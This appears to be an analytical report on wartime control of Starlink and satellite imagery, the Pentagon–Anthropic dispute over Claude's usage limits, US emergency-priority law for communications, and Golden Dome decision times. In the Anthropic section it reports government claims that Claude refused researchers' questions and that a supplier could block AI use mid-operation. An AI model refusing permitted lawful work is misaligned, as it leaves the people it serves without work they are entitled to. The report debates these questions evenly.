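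## Starlink and satellite images in wartime: who may cut off access

Someone at a company or in a government can cut off a satellite link in wartime by changing a setting, without damaging any satellite. Nobody can claim compensation for this under the Liability Convention. The US weapons directive does not apply either, since a satellite that carries messages or takes pictures is not a weapon. Yet whoever controls the settings can stop an attack, and in 2022 a businessman, Elon Musk, had that control over Starlink service in Crimea.

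### How software grants or refuses a connection

Suppose a Ukrainian artillery battery corrects its fire with live drone video received through a Starlink terminal. The terminal needs an active account. The network's software may also check whether the terminal is on an approved list and in an area with coverage, and how fast it is moving. When many users share the same capacity, the account's service tier can affect how much of it the battery gets. If a check fails, the guns still work, but the crew can no longer see where its shells land.

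These controls fail in different ways. A geographic limit, or geofence, cuts off everyone inside a boundary, so it cannot distinguish between two armies a kilometre apart. The country where an account was opened doesn't reliably show who is using the terminal. Russian units probably used accounts registered abroad, according to Euromaidan Press' *Can Starlink block Russian drones?*, and a terminal donated to Ukraine from Poland may also have a foreign account. A speed limit disconnects a fast drone, but also an ambulance with a terminal on its roof. An approved list can distinguish two terminals in the same field, provided that every legitimate user has registered. Throttling slows traffic without cutting it off, which might leave the battery with text messages but no usable video.

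### Crimea, September 2022

In September 2022, Ukraine tried to attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, with explosive sea drones that relied on Starlink. A year later, in his biography of Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, Walter Isaacson wrote that the drones "lost connectivity and washed ashore harmlessly" (quoted in Snopes, 2023). Press reports based on the book said that SpaceX had cut the service just as the attack began. According to Isaacson, Musk feared that Russia would respond with nuclear weapons.

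Isaacson soon corrected a central part of this. The Washington Post, which had published an extract, printed a correction. According to the correction, which The Daily Wire quotes, Musk had blocked coverage within 100 km of the Crimean coast before the attack, and he refused to turn it on when the Ukrainians discovered the block and asked him to. Isaacson added that the Ukrainians had thought the coverage reached Crimea. His publisher promised to correct future editions, ABC 17 News reported.

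Musk said that the regions "were not activated" and that SpaceX "did not deactivate anything", according to Fortune (2023). His account and the Post's correction now agree that he refused a request and did not cut off service during an attack. They still differ slightly on what happened earlier. According to the Post's correction, he disabled coverage at some point, while Musk says there was never any coverage to disable.

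Musk also said he refused because SpaceX would have been complicit in a major act of war, and because US sanctions barred the company from turning on the service in Crimea without explicit government approval. The Kyiv Independent reported that he told a conference he would have obeyed a presidential directive to turn it on. If the sanctions decided the matter, SpaceX was carrying out a government's rule, and Musk's opinion of the attack made no difference. But he also compared the plan to Pearl Harbor, which sounds like his own judgment, and he may well have refused even without sanctions.

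By his account, then, the US president could have reversed the refusal. The Ukrainians appealed to Musk instead, in the middle of the night. Nobody seems to have told their planners where the coverage ended, although they could have planned around a known boundary. They also had little basis for a legal claim. SpaceX was supplying terminals free of charge and had no military contract at the time, according to Fortune (2023). Senator Elizabeth Warren later demanded an investigation, as the Ukrainian media institute IMI (2023) noted.

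### Kherson, later that month

Reuters published a more serious allegation in July 2025, in an investigation reprinted by the Daily Asian Age as *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025). Around 30 September 2022, Ukrainian troops were pushing towards Kherson, in the south. Three people familiar with the order said that Musk told a senior engineer, Michael Nicolls, to cut coverage there and in other areas Russia had seized. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals.

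During the outage, Ukrainian drones stopped sending pictures and long-range artillery struggled to hit its targets, according to accounts from the Ukrainian side. A Ukrainian military official and an adviser to the armed forces blamed the outage for the failure to surround a Russian position at Beryslav. Ukraine still retook the town, so the outage may have delayed the advance more than it changed the result.

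SpaceX called the Reuters report "inaccurate" without specifying any error, and Musk and Nicolls did not respond. A few months earlier, Musk had written about cutting off Starlink in Ukraine, "We would never do such a thing." The outage is fairly well established, because some media reported it at the time and people near the front described it separately. The claim that Musk ordered it rests on three unnamed sources. They agree on the order but could only guess at his reason, and Reuters could not establish exactly when he gave the order or how long the outage lasted.

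If their account is right, the Kherson order differed from the refusal over Crimea because it cut off, without warning, a working service that troops had built their operation around. The troops could not tell whether the cause was a fault, sabotage or a decision. Ukrainian officials phoned the Pentagon, which could explain very little. According to a former White House staffer, some senior US officials apparently shared the fear of Russian escalation, but Reuters could not determine whether anyone in government discussed the outage with Musk. As far as anyone has shown, only Musk or somebody acting for him at SpaceX could have restored the service.

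### What the Pentagon's contract may have changed

In February 2023, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had never intended Ukraine to use Starlink "for offensive purposes". She said it had taken steps to prevent some uses, including drone attacks, but did not describe those steps. Users could therefore know that drone use was restricted, but not what would trigger the restriction.

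In June 2023, the Pentagon confirmed that it had a contract with SpaceX for Starlink service in Ukraine but did not publish the terms. The contract made the US government a paying customer, which gave it more influence than a recipient of free terminals would have. Outsiders cannot tell whether the contract lets the Pentagon order coverage in a given area, requires SpaceX to give notice before changing the service, or keeps the limits on drone attacks. Ukraine may not be able to enforce the contract, since normally only the signatories can.

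After the Crimea story broke that September, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall raised the question of whether future contracts should state explicitly that the military could use its purchases in war, Fortune reported.

The Pentagon's contract for Ukraine left open how far the US government could rely on Musk. During a quarrel with President Trump in 2025, Musk threatened to decommission a spacecraft that carries American astronauts. He retracted the threat, but according to the Reuters investigation, NASA lawyers felt they had to consider whether it amounted to notice of termination. Lori Garver, a former deputy head of NASA, said "there needs to be some contractual assurances" against such a cut-off.

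### Blocking Russia's terminals in 2026

Russia's armed forces were also using Starlink, although SpaceX has never officially sold it in Russia. The Carnegie Endowment reports that terminals arrived through third countries and were registered to front men. By the end of 2025, Russian forces had attached them to drones that could strike up to 80 km behind the front. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, explained in RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine launches verification of Starlink terminals* (2026) that these drones were hard to shoot down because they flew low, resisted jamming and let an operator steer in real time.

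Fedorov said on 29 January 2026 that his team had contacted SpaceX. Within days, the company introduced a temporary speed limit of about 75 km/h for terminals, according to the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington. The limit worked because the Russian drones flew faster than that, while Ukrainian drones were generally slower. On 2 February, the Ukrainian government announced a longer-term rule that only terminals on an approved list would work in the country. Registered terminals also had to stay still or move slowly, The Record reported.

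Responsibility for these rules is easier to trace than it was in 2022. EMPR's *Fedorov Announces Starlink Terminal Verification in Ukraine and Fight Against Russian Drones* reports that Ukraine proposed several technical solutions and agreed on measures with Musk and Shotwell. The Cabinet of Ministers then adopted a resolution, and *Countering russian drones*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, says the ministry would carry it out in coordination with SpaceX. Kyiv can amend its list, and SpaceX can presumably stop applying it. Neither can run the scheme alone, because the ministry knows which users are legitimate and SpaceX operates the network.

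Civilians could also keep their service by registering with one free visit to a public service centre, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Begins Tracking Starlink Terminals to Disable Those Used by Russian Forces*. With more than 50,000 terminals in the country, some owners probably missed the announcement or could not easily travel. Still, unlike the troops near Kherson, someone whose connection failed in February could find out why and do something about it.

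A source in Ukraine's General Staff said the block had disrupted Russian command and led to fewer attacks in some areas, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026). The source is anonymous and on one side of the war, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Russia never had a right to the service, and SpaceX and Ukraine both wanted to end Russia's use of it, so the block did not test what happens when the company and the government disagree.

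### Satellite images

Governments also cut off access. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which buys commercial satellite images for the US government, shares many of them with allies through an online portal. In March 2025, while the White House was pressing Ukraine over peace talks, the US government suspended Ukrainian users' accounts. Maxar, the American company that supplied many of the images, confirmed the suspension and attributed it to the government. Access returned within days, after the United States agreed on 11 March to resume sharing intelligence.

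The US government stopped sharing satellite images that it had bought as a customer and had been giving Ukraine voluntarily. This required no change to the satellites themselves. Ukraine could still seek images from other suppliers, including European ones, but that may not have helped a unit planning a strike that week.

The US government has a stronger power as a regulator. An American company needs a licence from the Commerce Department to operate a private imaging satellite. Under rules from 2020, the department can order some licensees to temporarily limit what they photograph or release, on grounds of national security or foreign policy. This power is often called "shutter control". The rules classify satellites by how unusual their images are. Satellites whose images buyers could also get from foreign companies are exempt from these orders, because a restriction would hurt the American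 seller without hiding anything.

The US government can also restrict access to satellite images without issuing an order. In 2001, it bought about two months of exclusive rights to the Ikonos satellite's images of Afghanistan. During the 2026 war with Iran, the American company Planet Labs reportedly withheld images of the region after the government asked it to. A company that depends on government contracts may find such a request hard to refuse, and customers who lose access have no published order to challenge.

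Journalists, aid agencies and anyone investigating a strike are among those who lose access to images. At Minab, a commercial satellite image showed that the school was separate from the naval base. The licensing rules let the government restrict images to protect its troops by concealing their location, but those restrictions can also hide evidence of what the troops did.

### The clause against switching off AI

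The US government has tried to limit suppliers' power over military AI. The White House memorandum of June 2026 on AI in national security requires agencies to ensure that no commercial entity or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that US forces depend on. It also bars material changes to such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies may do this "through contractual clauses or other means".

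The clause is about capability, so a promise never to use a switch may not satisfy it. A company that runs the model on its own servers can always turn the model off. The government might have to run a copy itself and decide when to install updates. Even then, the company may have trained the model to decline certain requests, and controlling the servers would not change that training.

The clause's effect on Starlink is less clear. A satellite link is not an AI system in the ordinary sense, but if a unit can reach its targeting software only through that link, a company that cuts the link prevents the unit from using the software. A broad reading would cover much of the communications industry, which the drafters may not have intended. The clause's stated purpose is to protect American forces, so under either reading it would not have helped the artillery battery in Ukraine. It also does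 not stop the US government itself from cutting off anyone's access.

Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies, even if they are only subcontractors. An agency can grant an exception for up to a year if national security requires it, but must report it to the White House within 30 days. The memorandum also directs agencies to bring in models from several companies quickly. Having several suppliers seems a better protection than the clause, since a unit with a working alternative depends less on any one supplier.

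### Anthropic's two limits

Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* connects the clause to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over its Claude models. In July 2025, Anthropic and three other AI companies each won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. That September, the department demanded that Claude be available for "all lawful uses", according to Anthropic's later court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

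Anthropic gave different reasons for its limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Harris and Cho's briefing for Congress, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, quotes the company's claim that current models are not "reliable enough to be used in fully autonomous weapons" and would endanger troops and civilians. The company regards mass surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, an objection that would apply even if the model worked perfectly.

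The Pentagon holds that a supplier should not choose which lawful operations its product will support. Emil Michael, its technology chief, said in November that Anthropic's terms barred the use of its software for managing battles and developing weapons, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He asked who supplies the department if not weapons developers. The restrictions he described are much broader than the two limits in Anthropic's petition. Michael and Anthropic may be describing different drafts or stages of the negotiations, but the public record does not settle this.

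The government also feared that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an active operation. It told the court that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

On 27 February 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. In early March, Defense Secretary Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two different laws. The Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. The Pentagon still used Claude in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report relayed by Freedom Bunker. This supports the Pentagon's claim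 that it had come to depend on Claude, but makes it harder to argue that Claude is too dangerous to use.

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts and got opposite results.

In August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the designation under a military procurement law. That law concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, and she found that enforcing contract terms in good faith did not qualify. She also ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it due process beforehand, according to a CNN report quoted in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026).

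On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains the reasoning. The law behind that designation covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that training a model not to do certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the company's motive. It also found no retaliation, because the department had kept doing business with Anthropic through years of public statements about AI safety.

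Judge Henderson argued in dissent that "manipulate" should mean something deceptive or subversive, like the words around it. Otherwise, the government could designate any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction it disliked. The National Law Review's article gives the ordinary example of a software company that can suspend customers who don't pay. The majority answered that the text concerns what a supplier does to a product's function, and that a user whose software won't perform a task can't proceed, whether or not the supplier acted maliciously.

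Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed it on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, but that is a small sample. News searches up to early December 2026 found no decision, so the designation upheld in September still applied.

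### Should a government or a supplier decide?

The first argument for leaving the choice to elected governments is that voters can dismiss a president who cuts off an ally or starts a reckless operation, but not the owner of a satellite network. Martha Lane Fox, a member of Britain's House of Lords, complained that control of Starlink "rests solely with Musk" and that his whims determine who gets a vital service. Governments also have intelligence that suppliers lack, and they answer for the wider war. If a company's engineers misjudge the risk of escalation, neither voters nor a military inquiry can hold them to account.

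This argument is strong against the Kherson order, if it happened as described, but it leaves open which elected government should decide. Ukraine's government wanted the coverage, and Ukrainian voters had no say when the United States suspended their country's access to satellite images. Washington would have been more accountable than Musk for an order like the one at Kherson, but mostly to Americans.

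It also matters who in the government decides. The Pentagon asked to be allowed every lawful use, and it is usually the first to judge what is lawful. Nguyen wants Congress to set the limits, because a statute would bind the executive as well as the supplier. Horowitz wants Congress to keep paying attention, but warns that parts of the administration may not feel bound by its rules. Congress legislates slowly, and a statute about AI models would not help an official who has an hour to decide on satellite coverage over a battlefield.

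One argument for letting suppliers refuse is that selling a product does not oblige a company to support every use of it. A manufacturer may also know better than the buyer where its product fails. If Anthropic is right that its models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, a government that overrides the company's limit does not make them more reliable. People also have a moral interest in not helping with acts they consider wrong, even lawful ones. Musk appealed to the same interest in his remark about complicity, and anyone who admires either his refusal or Anthropic's should be able to explain why the other was worse.

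Timing may distinguish Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon from the Starlink case near Kherson. Anthropic was still negotiating terms, so the Pentagon could look for another supplier before agreeing to anything. The troops near Kherson had no such chance. But the difference is smaller than it looks, because the Pentagon had already built Claude into its systems and feared a refusal in the middle of an operation. In the Crimea case, the troops didn't know that they had no working service to lose.

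It also matters whether the customer has an alternative. By May 2026, xAI, Google and six other companies had agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified systems, according to Harris and Cho. Replacing Claude would take time and money, but the work could go on. Ukraine had no comparable replacement for Starlink in September 2022. A supplier's freedom to refuse is much easier to defend when the customer can go elsewhere. A supplier without rivals should at least have to give notice before it withdraws a service that people's lives depend on.

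A government can also do more than take its business elsewhere. The designation restricts what other companies may use in their work for the Pentagon. Horowitz asks how the United States gains from losing the talent and technology of one of its leading AI companies. The appeals court accepted that a complete break was reasonable because checking each use of Claude would have been slow and uncertain.

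### Those who had no part in the quarrel

Suppose a small company makes brackets for military aircraft and uses accounting software that includes Claude. The ban covers products used in performing a federal contract, but it is unclear whether accounting counts. According to the National Law Review's article, some contractors will probably remove Anthropic's products entirely to be safe. If the bracket maker did so, it would have to pay for new software because of a dispute it had no part in. The June memorandum would not help, since it creates no rights enforceable against the government. Anthropic estimates that it has lost billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, but no court has awarded it damages.

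Suppose a clinic near Beryslav had used a Starlink terminal to consult doctors in Kyiv in September 2022. A geofence drawn to stop an army would have cut off the clinic too. If SpaceX may refuse service at will, the clinic's only recourse is its contract, and the clinic may not have one if a charity donated the terminal. If the US government decides instead, the clinic, as a foreign user challenging an American security decision, would have great difficulty finding a court to hear its complaint.

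Neither argument provides the rules needed for a lawful order to serve the clinic first or to pay it for the outage. The Ukrainian list of 2026 gave such a clinic only a way to get its connection back, by taking its terminal's details to a public office and proving that it was a clinic.

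## Priority orders and payment: emergency rules for communications and commercial satellites

In the United States, a hospital can arrange for the telephone company to repair its line before most other customers' lines. Several laws establish before an emergency who gets service first, who may order it and sometimes who receives payment. Each lets the government issue some form of priority order, a lawful instruction that a provider serve one user before others. Lawmakers and regulators wrote the rules mostly with telephone companies, factories and radio stations in mind, so the rules fit satellites unevenly.

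### A place in the repair queue

The Telecommunications Service Priority system (TSP) ranks communications services by how badly the country would need them in an emergency. Under the FCC's *Appendix A to Part 64*, a participating provider must install or repair a ranked service before an unranked one. The Department of Homeland Security assigns the ranks, and the FCC oversees the system. The *Service Vendor Guide* (2025) from CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency, tells providers how to comply.

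The levels run from 1, the highest, to 5:

- Level 1 is normally for links essential to national survival, such as presidential communications and warnings of catastrophic attack.
- Levels 2 to 5 cover military command, diplomacy, intelligence and national space operations.
- Levels 3 to 5 cover hospitals, police, air traffic control and public utilities.
- Levels 4 and 5 cover food distribution, banking and energy supply.

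There is also a level E for installing new lines in an emergency, which lapses after 30 days unless the department extends it.

A hospital must apply for a rank for each service and find a federal agency to sponsor the application. If no agency agrees, it can apply directly and show that it tried. It pays any authorised costs and must justify its rank again at least every three years. At rank 3, a repair crew comes out at night when necessary. At rank 4, a crew comes out after hours if the next business day is more than 24 hours away, so a hospital that loses its line on a Tuesday night may have to wait until Wednesday morning, but one that loses it on a Friday evening should not have to wait until Monday.

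If the department refuses a rank or sets it too low, the hospital has 30 days to appeal to the department. The Department of Homeland Security's form, *TSP Action Appeal for Service Users* (2023), gives an estimated completion time of about 25 minutes. If that appeal fails, the hospital has another 30 days to appeal to the FCC, and other parties then get 20 days to respond. The process can help a hospital prepare for a future earthquake, but it is too slow to help during one.

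To free capacity for a ranked user, a provider must use spare capacity first, then interrupt unranked services while leaving enough for the general public, and only then interrupt ranked ones, starting with the lowest. It doesn't need the consent of a customer whose service it interrupts, but it must make its best effort to tell them why the service has stopped and for how long. It may not reveal details of the ranked service to people with no need to know them. The rule provides no compensation for the interrupted customer, and its appeals clause covers those who hold or seek a rank and their sponsors.

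The Government Emergency Telecommunications Service (GETS) gives priority to individual calls. An official or hospital manager with a GETS card dials an access number and enters a PIN, and the telephone networks try to put the call through ahead of ordinary ones. GETS helps when the lines work but too many people are calling at once, while Telecommunications Service Priority (TSP) covers installing and repairing the lines.

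TSP is only partly binding, although a Space Review article proposing a similar scheme for satellites describes both precedents as binding. Common carriers (companies that offer telephone service to the general public) and providers whose services connect to theirs must participate for traditional voice circuits. FCC rules make participation voluntary for data, video and internet calls, so a satellite internet company could decline. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, had urged the FCC to update the scheme partly because companies that were not common carriers had become able and willing to give emergency users priority.

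### What the President can order in wartime

Section 706 of the Communications Act (47 U.S.C. § 606) gives the President two relevant powers, which differ in when they apply and who gets paid.

Subsection (a) lets the President order carriers to give priority to communications essential to national defence. It applies only during "a war in which the United States is engaged". The text does not specify whether the war must be declared, and Congress has not declared one since 1942. A carrier that obeys the order is exempt from civil and criminal liability for doing so.

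Subsection (c) lets the President close a radio station or hand its use or control to a government department. It requires a proclamation, but the grounds are much wider than war and include a threat of war, a public disaster or "other national emergency". After a severe earthquake, the President could therefore take over a radio network under subsection (c), but could not use subsection (a) to order a carrier to put hospitals first. (Subsection (d) has similar powers over wire networks, but only for war or the threat of it.)

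President Roosevelt used such powers three days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, when he issued an order on the control of radio stations and the priority of communications. President Truman revoked the order in 1947. Today the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would exercise the powers, once the President had made the necessary findings and proclamations. A company that wilfully disobeys faces a fine of only $5,000, but an individual can go to prison for a year, or for 20 years if they intended to injure the United States.

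Under subsection (e), the President determines the "just compensation" and certifies the amount to Congress, which has to appropriate the money. An owner who accepts the amount gets all of it, while one who rejects it gets 75 per cent and may sue the United States for the rest.

Suppose the President certifies $40 million for a month's use of a satellite network, and the owner thinks it is too little. She receives $30 million and sues. If the court sets just compensation at $48 million, she gets another $18 million. If it sets $36 million, she gets only another $6 million, which leaves her with $4 million less than if she had accepted the offer. The clause sets no deadlines, so she may have to pay her staff out of the $30 million for years. Her terms are still better than some, since a 1941 U.S. statute on requisitioned property advanced only 50 per cent to owners who sued.

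The clause requires payment only for "such use or control", words that come from subsections (c) and (d). A priority order under subsection (a) involves neither, so the carrier gets immunity but no compensation under this section, though it can presumably bill the government as usual. Closing a station doesn't seem to count either, so on a natural reading the government must pay if it uses a satellite beam but owes nothing under this statute if it switches the beam off. The owner could still argue that the Constitution requires payment.

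The money also goes to owners. Nothing in the section pays a customer who has lost service.

### Orders that go ahead of other contracts

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government place priority-rated purchase orders. A supplier must generally accept a rated order and fill it before unrated ones, even if other customers ordered months earlier. The Act applies in peacetime, and the government has used it for products ranging from jet engines to ventilators.

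The supplier gets its normal price, because the U.S. Code's *Liability for compliance with invalid regulations* bars it from charging more for a priority order. The same section frees the supplier from paying damages or penalties for anything that follows "directly or indirectly" from obeying the order, even if a court later finds the order invalid.

*Defending the Producers*, an article for defence lawyers, argues that the Act's protection should also cover claims by people hurt by a faulty product that the government had ordered, but acknowledges that others interpret the Act differently. A customer's complaint about late delivery is a much easier case, because the government ordered the delay.

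Under the Act's termination clause in the U.S. Code, the part containing the priority power expires unless Congress renews it, but the suppliers' immunity does not expire. A satellite company that received a rated order would therefore want to check first that the power was still in force.

### The Space Force's reserve

Since 2022, the US Space Force has tried to arrange wartime capacity by agreement. Its Commercial Augmentation Space Reserve (CASR) signs peacetime contracts with companies that promise to provide more capacity when the military needs it. On 22 October 2026 it announced its first operational group. *Space Force Picks Six Companies for Commercial Reserve Fleet* (Albon, 2026) lists them as Anduril, Intrack, Slingshot, LeoLabs, the Australian firm EOS and the Canadian firm Northstar. All six track objects in orbit, and none was chosen to carry communications.

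The companies promise an agreed level of service in normal times and extra capacity on demand. Members of the reserve also take part in wargames and receive intelligence about threats, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force's Commercial Reserve Fleet Moves Out of Pilot Phase*. In *Space Systems Command's CASR Conducts Second Wargame*, Sodders describes a two-day game in July 2025 that used data from real events.

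The trigger for the extra capacity is rather loosely defined. In DefenseScoop's *Space Force advances towards operationalizing commercial reserve fleet in 2026*, Col. Tim Trimailo, who runs the programme's office, spoke of a "crisis or conflict" and called the agreements "contracts we can turn on very quickly". The Space Force's October announcement, quoted in Defense Daily's *Space Systems Command Makes CASR Awards for Space Domain Awareness*, refers only to "periods of increased demand", which might include a satellite breaking up in peacetime.

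Defense News' *Space Force plans to award 20 contracts for commercial reserve by 2026* (2024) described a design in which the contracts fix the price of extra capacity beforehand. The first six contracts are worth only $1.37 million together, or about $228,000 each, according to The Vanguard USA's *Space Force names first six CASR space tracking firms*, and industry sources said such contracts tend to last no more than six months. Clayton Swope of CSIS objected that "companies do not build extra capacity for sport". He has a point, because a promise of surge capacity is worth little if the company has already sold everything it has. Trimailo had already acknowledged that the initial sums were fairly low, and said that more firms could join later.

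The treatment of other customers is still unresolved. The Space Force has discussed a "denial of service" order, which would require a company to stop selling to certain customers or in certain regions during a long war. Some companies have told it that this could break their existing contracts. The Pentagon also hasn't decided whether to compensate a company if an enemy destroys its satellite. Col. Rich Kniseley, who ran the programme until 2025, told reporters that he had not wanted to wait for a complete solution. "We got the easier things on the pilots contracts," he said in Breaking Defense's *First Space Force civil reserve pilot contracts go to 4 space watch* (2025).

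The model for these arrangements is the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, in which airlines promise aircraft to the military in an emergency and get access to government business in return. The military last activated it in August 2021, to help evacuate people from Afghanistan. The airlines supplied 18 aircraft, which flew between bases outside the country.

Satellites are harder to lend than airliners. An airline that gives up three jets can usually put its passengers on later flights, but a ship in the middle of the Pacific may have no other satellite network to use. Enemies are also more likely to interfere with space companies than with airlines, according to DefenseScoop. The government has long offered insurance for airliners on military work, but Defense News reported in 2024 that wartime insurance for satellites was still under study. Trimailo said adding satellite communications looked more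 complicated than his office had first thought. Satellite communications remain a candidate for the next stage.

### Forty units out of a hundred

Suppose a satellite internet company has 100 units of capacity and sells 90 of them for $1 million each per month. An attack-warning agency ranked at level 2 has five units, and a group of hospitals ranked at level 4 has ten. The other 75 go to unranked customers, including airlines, shipping lines, households and one hospital that never applied for a rank. The government now orders 40 units for the army. The company uses its ten spare units first, which leaves it 30 short.

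If the company has joined TSP and the army's request has level E, the company takes the 30 units from unranked customers, and the ranked hospitals stay connected. If the army needed 95 units, the company would first use the spare capacity and all 75 unranked units, provided that left enough for the public. It would then disconnect the ranked hospitals before taking any capacity from the warning agency.

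But the rule does not determine which 30 of the 75 units are dropped. The company can drop the airlines, the households or the unranked hospital under its own allocation rule, which its engineers may have written for ordinary congestion. The other laws don't determine this either, except that a department that takes control of the network under section 706(c) could make the choice itself.

| Legal route | What the operator gets | What displaced customers get |
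|---|---|---|
| TSP | Its authorised charges for the new service | Notice if possible, but no payment |
| Section 706(a), wartime priority | Immunity, and presumably its usual charges | Nothing, and no claim against the carrier |
| Section 706(c), use or control | Just compensation, with 75 per cent in advance if it sues | Nothing from the statute, but perhaps a contract claim |
| Defense Production Act | Its normal price and immunity from damages | No damages, but perhaps a refund |
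| CASR, if it expands to communications | The price in its contract | Whatever their own contracts provide |

The operator may earn more under a rated order. Before the order, it earned $90 million a month. Afterwards it earns $100 million, with $60 million from its remaining customers and $40 million from the army, because it has sold the ten spare units. It could still lose in the long run if the displaced customers sign up with a competitor and don't return.

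The customers bear most of the loss. Suppose the unranked hospital pays $3,000 a month and spends $200,000 diverting patients during the outage. If the order was rated, the Defense Production Act bars its claim for the $200,000. It can probably recover the $3,000, since refunding a service the company never supplied is not obviously "damages". The hospital might argue that the order required the company to cut off some customer, but not necessarily a hospital. This is a decent moral argument, but it would probably fail in court because the Act protects conduct that results "directly or indirectly" from complying with the order. The hospital would have a better case if the company had cut 35 units when it needed to cut only 30, and the hospital was among the extra five.

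The operator is more exposed under section 706(c) than under 706(a), because subsection (c) does not exempt it from its customers' claims. If its contracts have no exception for government orders, it may have to argue, at its own expense, that the takeover made performance impossible. A CASR contract would be riskier still, because the operator would have volunteered for it. Before signing one, the operator should change its other contracts to let it interrupt service, or ask the Pentagon to make the order a rated one.

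The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property, but a 1923 Supreme Court decision would count against the hospital if it claimed from the government instead. During the First World War, the government requisitioned a company's entire output of steel plate, and a buyer called Omnia lost a valuable contract for some of it. The Court held that the government owed Omnia nothing because it had only frustrated the contract, not taken it. The hospital is in much the same position, except that its contract is for bandwidth.

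### Which rules cover satellites, and which foreigners

Section 706(c) applies most clearly, because it covers stations and devices that emit radio waves within American jurisdiction. These plainly include a satellite company's ground stations in the United States, and very probably the satellites it operates under an American licence. The Defense Production Act probably applies too, because it covers almost any kind of contract and its definition of national defence includes space.

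Section 706(a) less clearly covers satellite internet companies. It applies to a "carrier", and a federal appeals court ruled in 2025 that broadband providers are not common carriers. A satellite telephone company might therefore have to obey a priority order that a satellite internet company could contest. The FCC rules on TSP address part of this problem by providing that the President's war powers may extend the mandatory duties to companies that are not common carriers. Until that happens, TSP is voluntary for satellite internet companies.

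A foreign government can apply for a TSP rank if an American agency sponsors it, but the scheme covers only domestic services and the American portion of international ones. If a clinic in Ukraine connects through an American company's satellite to a ground station in Poland, it is hard to identify an American portion of the service beyond the company's nationality. The FCC only encourages providers to make compatible arrangements for the foreign portions.

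Foreign customers who lose service may have a slightly better chance of recovering damages than American ones. An American court would apply the Defense Production Act and dismiss the claim, but a French court hearing a French airline's claim under a French contract might not accept an American order as a defence. An operator that wanted to avoid lawsuits would then have a reason to cut off Americans first, though it would probably struggle to justify that to Congress. A "denial of service" order under CASR could remove that choice by specifying which customers or regions to drop.

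## Golden Dome and proposals for a decision-maker who can be named and challenged

American law on priority and compensation is written for cases where somebody has time to issue an order, but Golden Dome, the missile shield that the United States is building, will sometimes leave no time for one. President Trump ordered the shield on 27 January 2025 as a defence against "any foreign aerial attack on the Homeland", a phrase quoted in the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs*. The present homeland defence is meant for an attack from North Korea or Iran. The think tank cites estimates of 460 long-range missiles in China and 330 land-based ones in Russia, so the new system might face hundreds of launches at once.

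According to La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense*, Golden Dome would use satellites to track missiles, interceptors to destroy them, and an automated command network to connect the two. Some interceptors would wait in low orbit. Twelve companies are building prototypes of these orbital interceptors under agreements worth up to $3.2 billion, and the Space Force wants to demonstrate them as part of the wider system by 2028. Defense Daily's *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI* describes four tests, beginning with designs and components and ending with proof that the interceptors work inside Golden Dome. All 12 companies had passed the first test by August 2026. ExecutiveGov's *Gen. Guetlein* reports that flight tests should begin in 2027 and that the Pentagon will decide on production only if the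 interceptors prove both effective and affordable.

### Thirty-five seconds to decide

A long-range missile is easiest to see while its engines burn, before it releases its warheads or decoys. The burn lasts roughly three minutes for a solid-fuel missile and up to about five for a liquid-fuel one. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, point out that an orbital interceptor can reach the missile during the burn only if the interceptor's orbit happens to bring it within range.

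Suppose the satellites need 45 seconds to detect the exhaust and confirm that it comes from a missile, and another 20 seconds to work out its course. The nearest interceptor is 400 km away and averages 5 km per second, so it would take about 80 seconds to arrive. These figures are illustrative, but they show how little time is left for a person to decide.

| Seconds | Three-minute burn | Five-minute burn |
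|---|---|---|
| Engines burn for | 180 | 300 |
| Detection and confirmation | 45 | 45 |
| Tracking | 20 | 20 |
| Interceptor flight | 80 | 80 |
| Left for a human decision | 35 | 155 |

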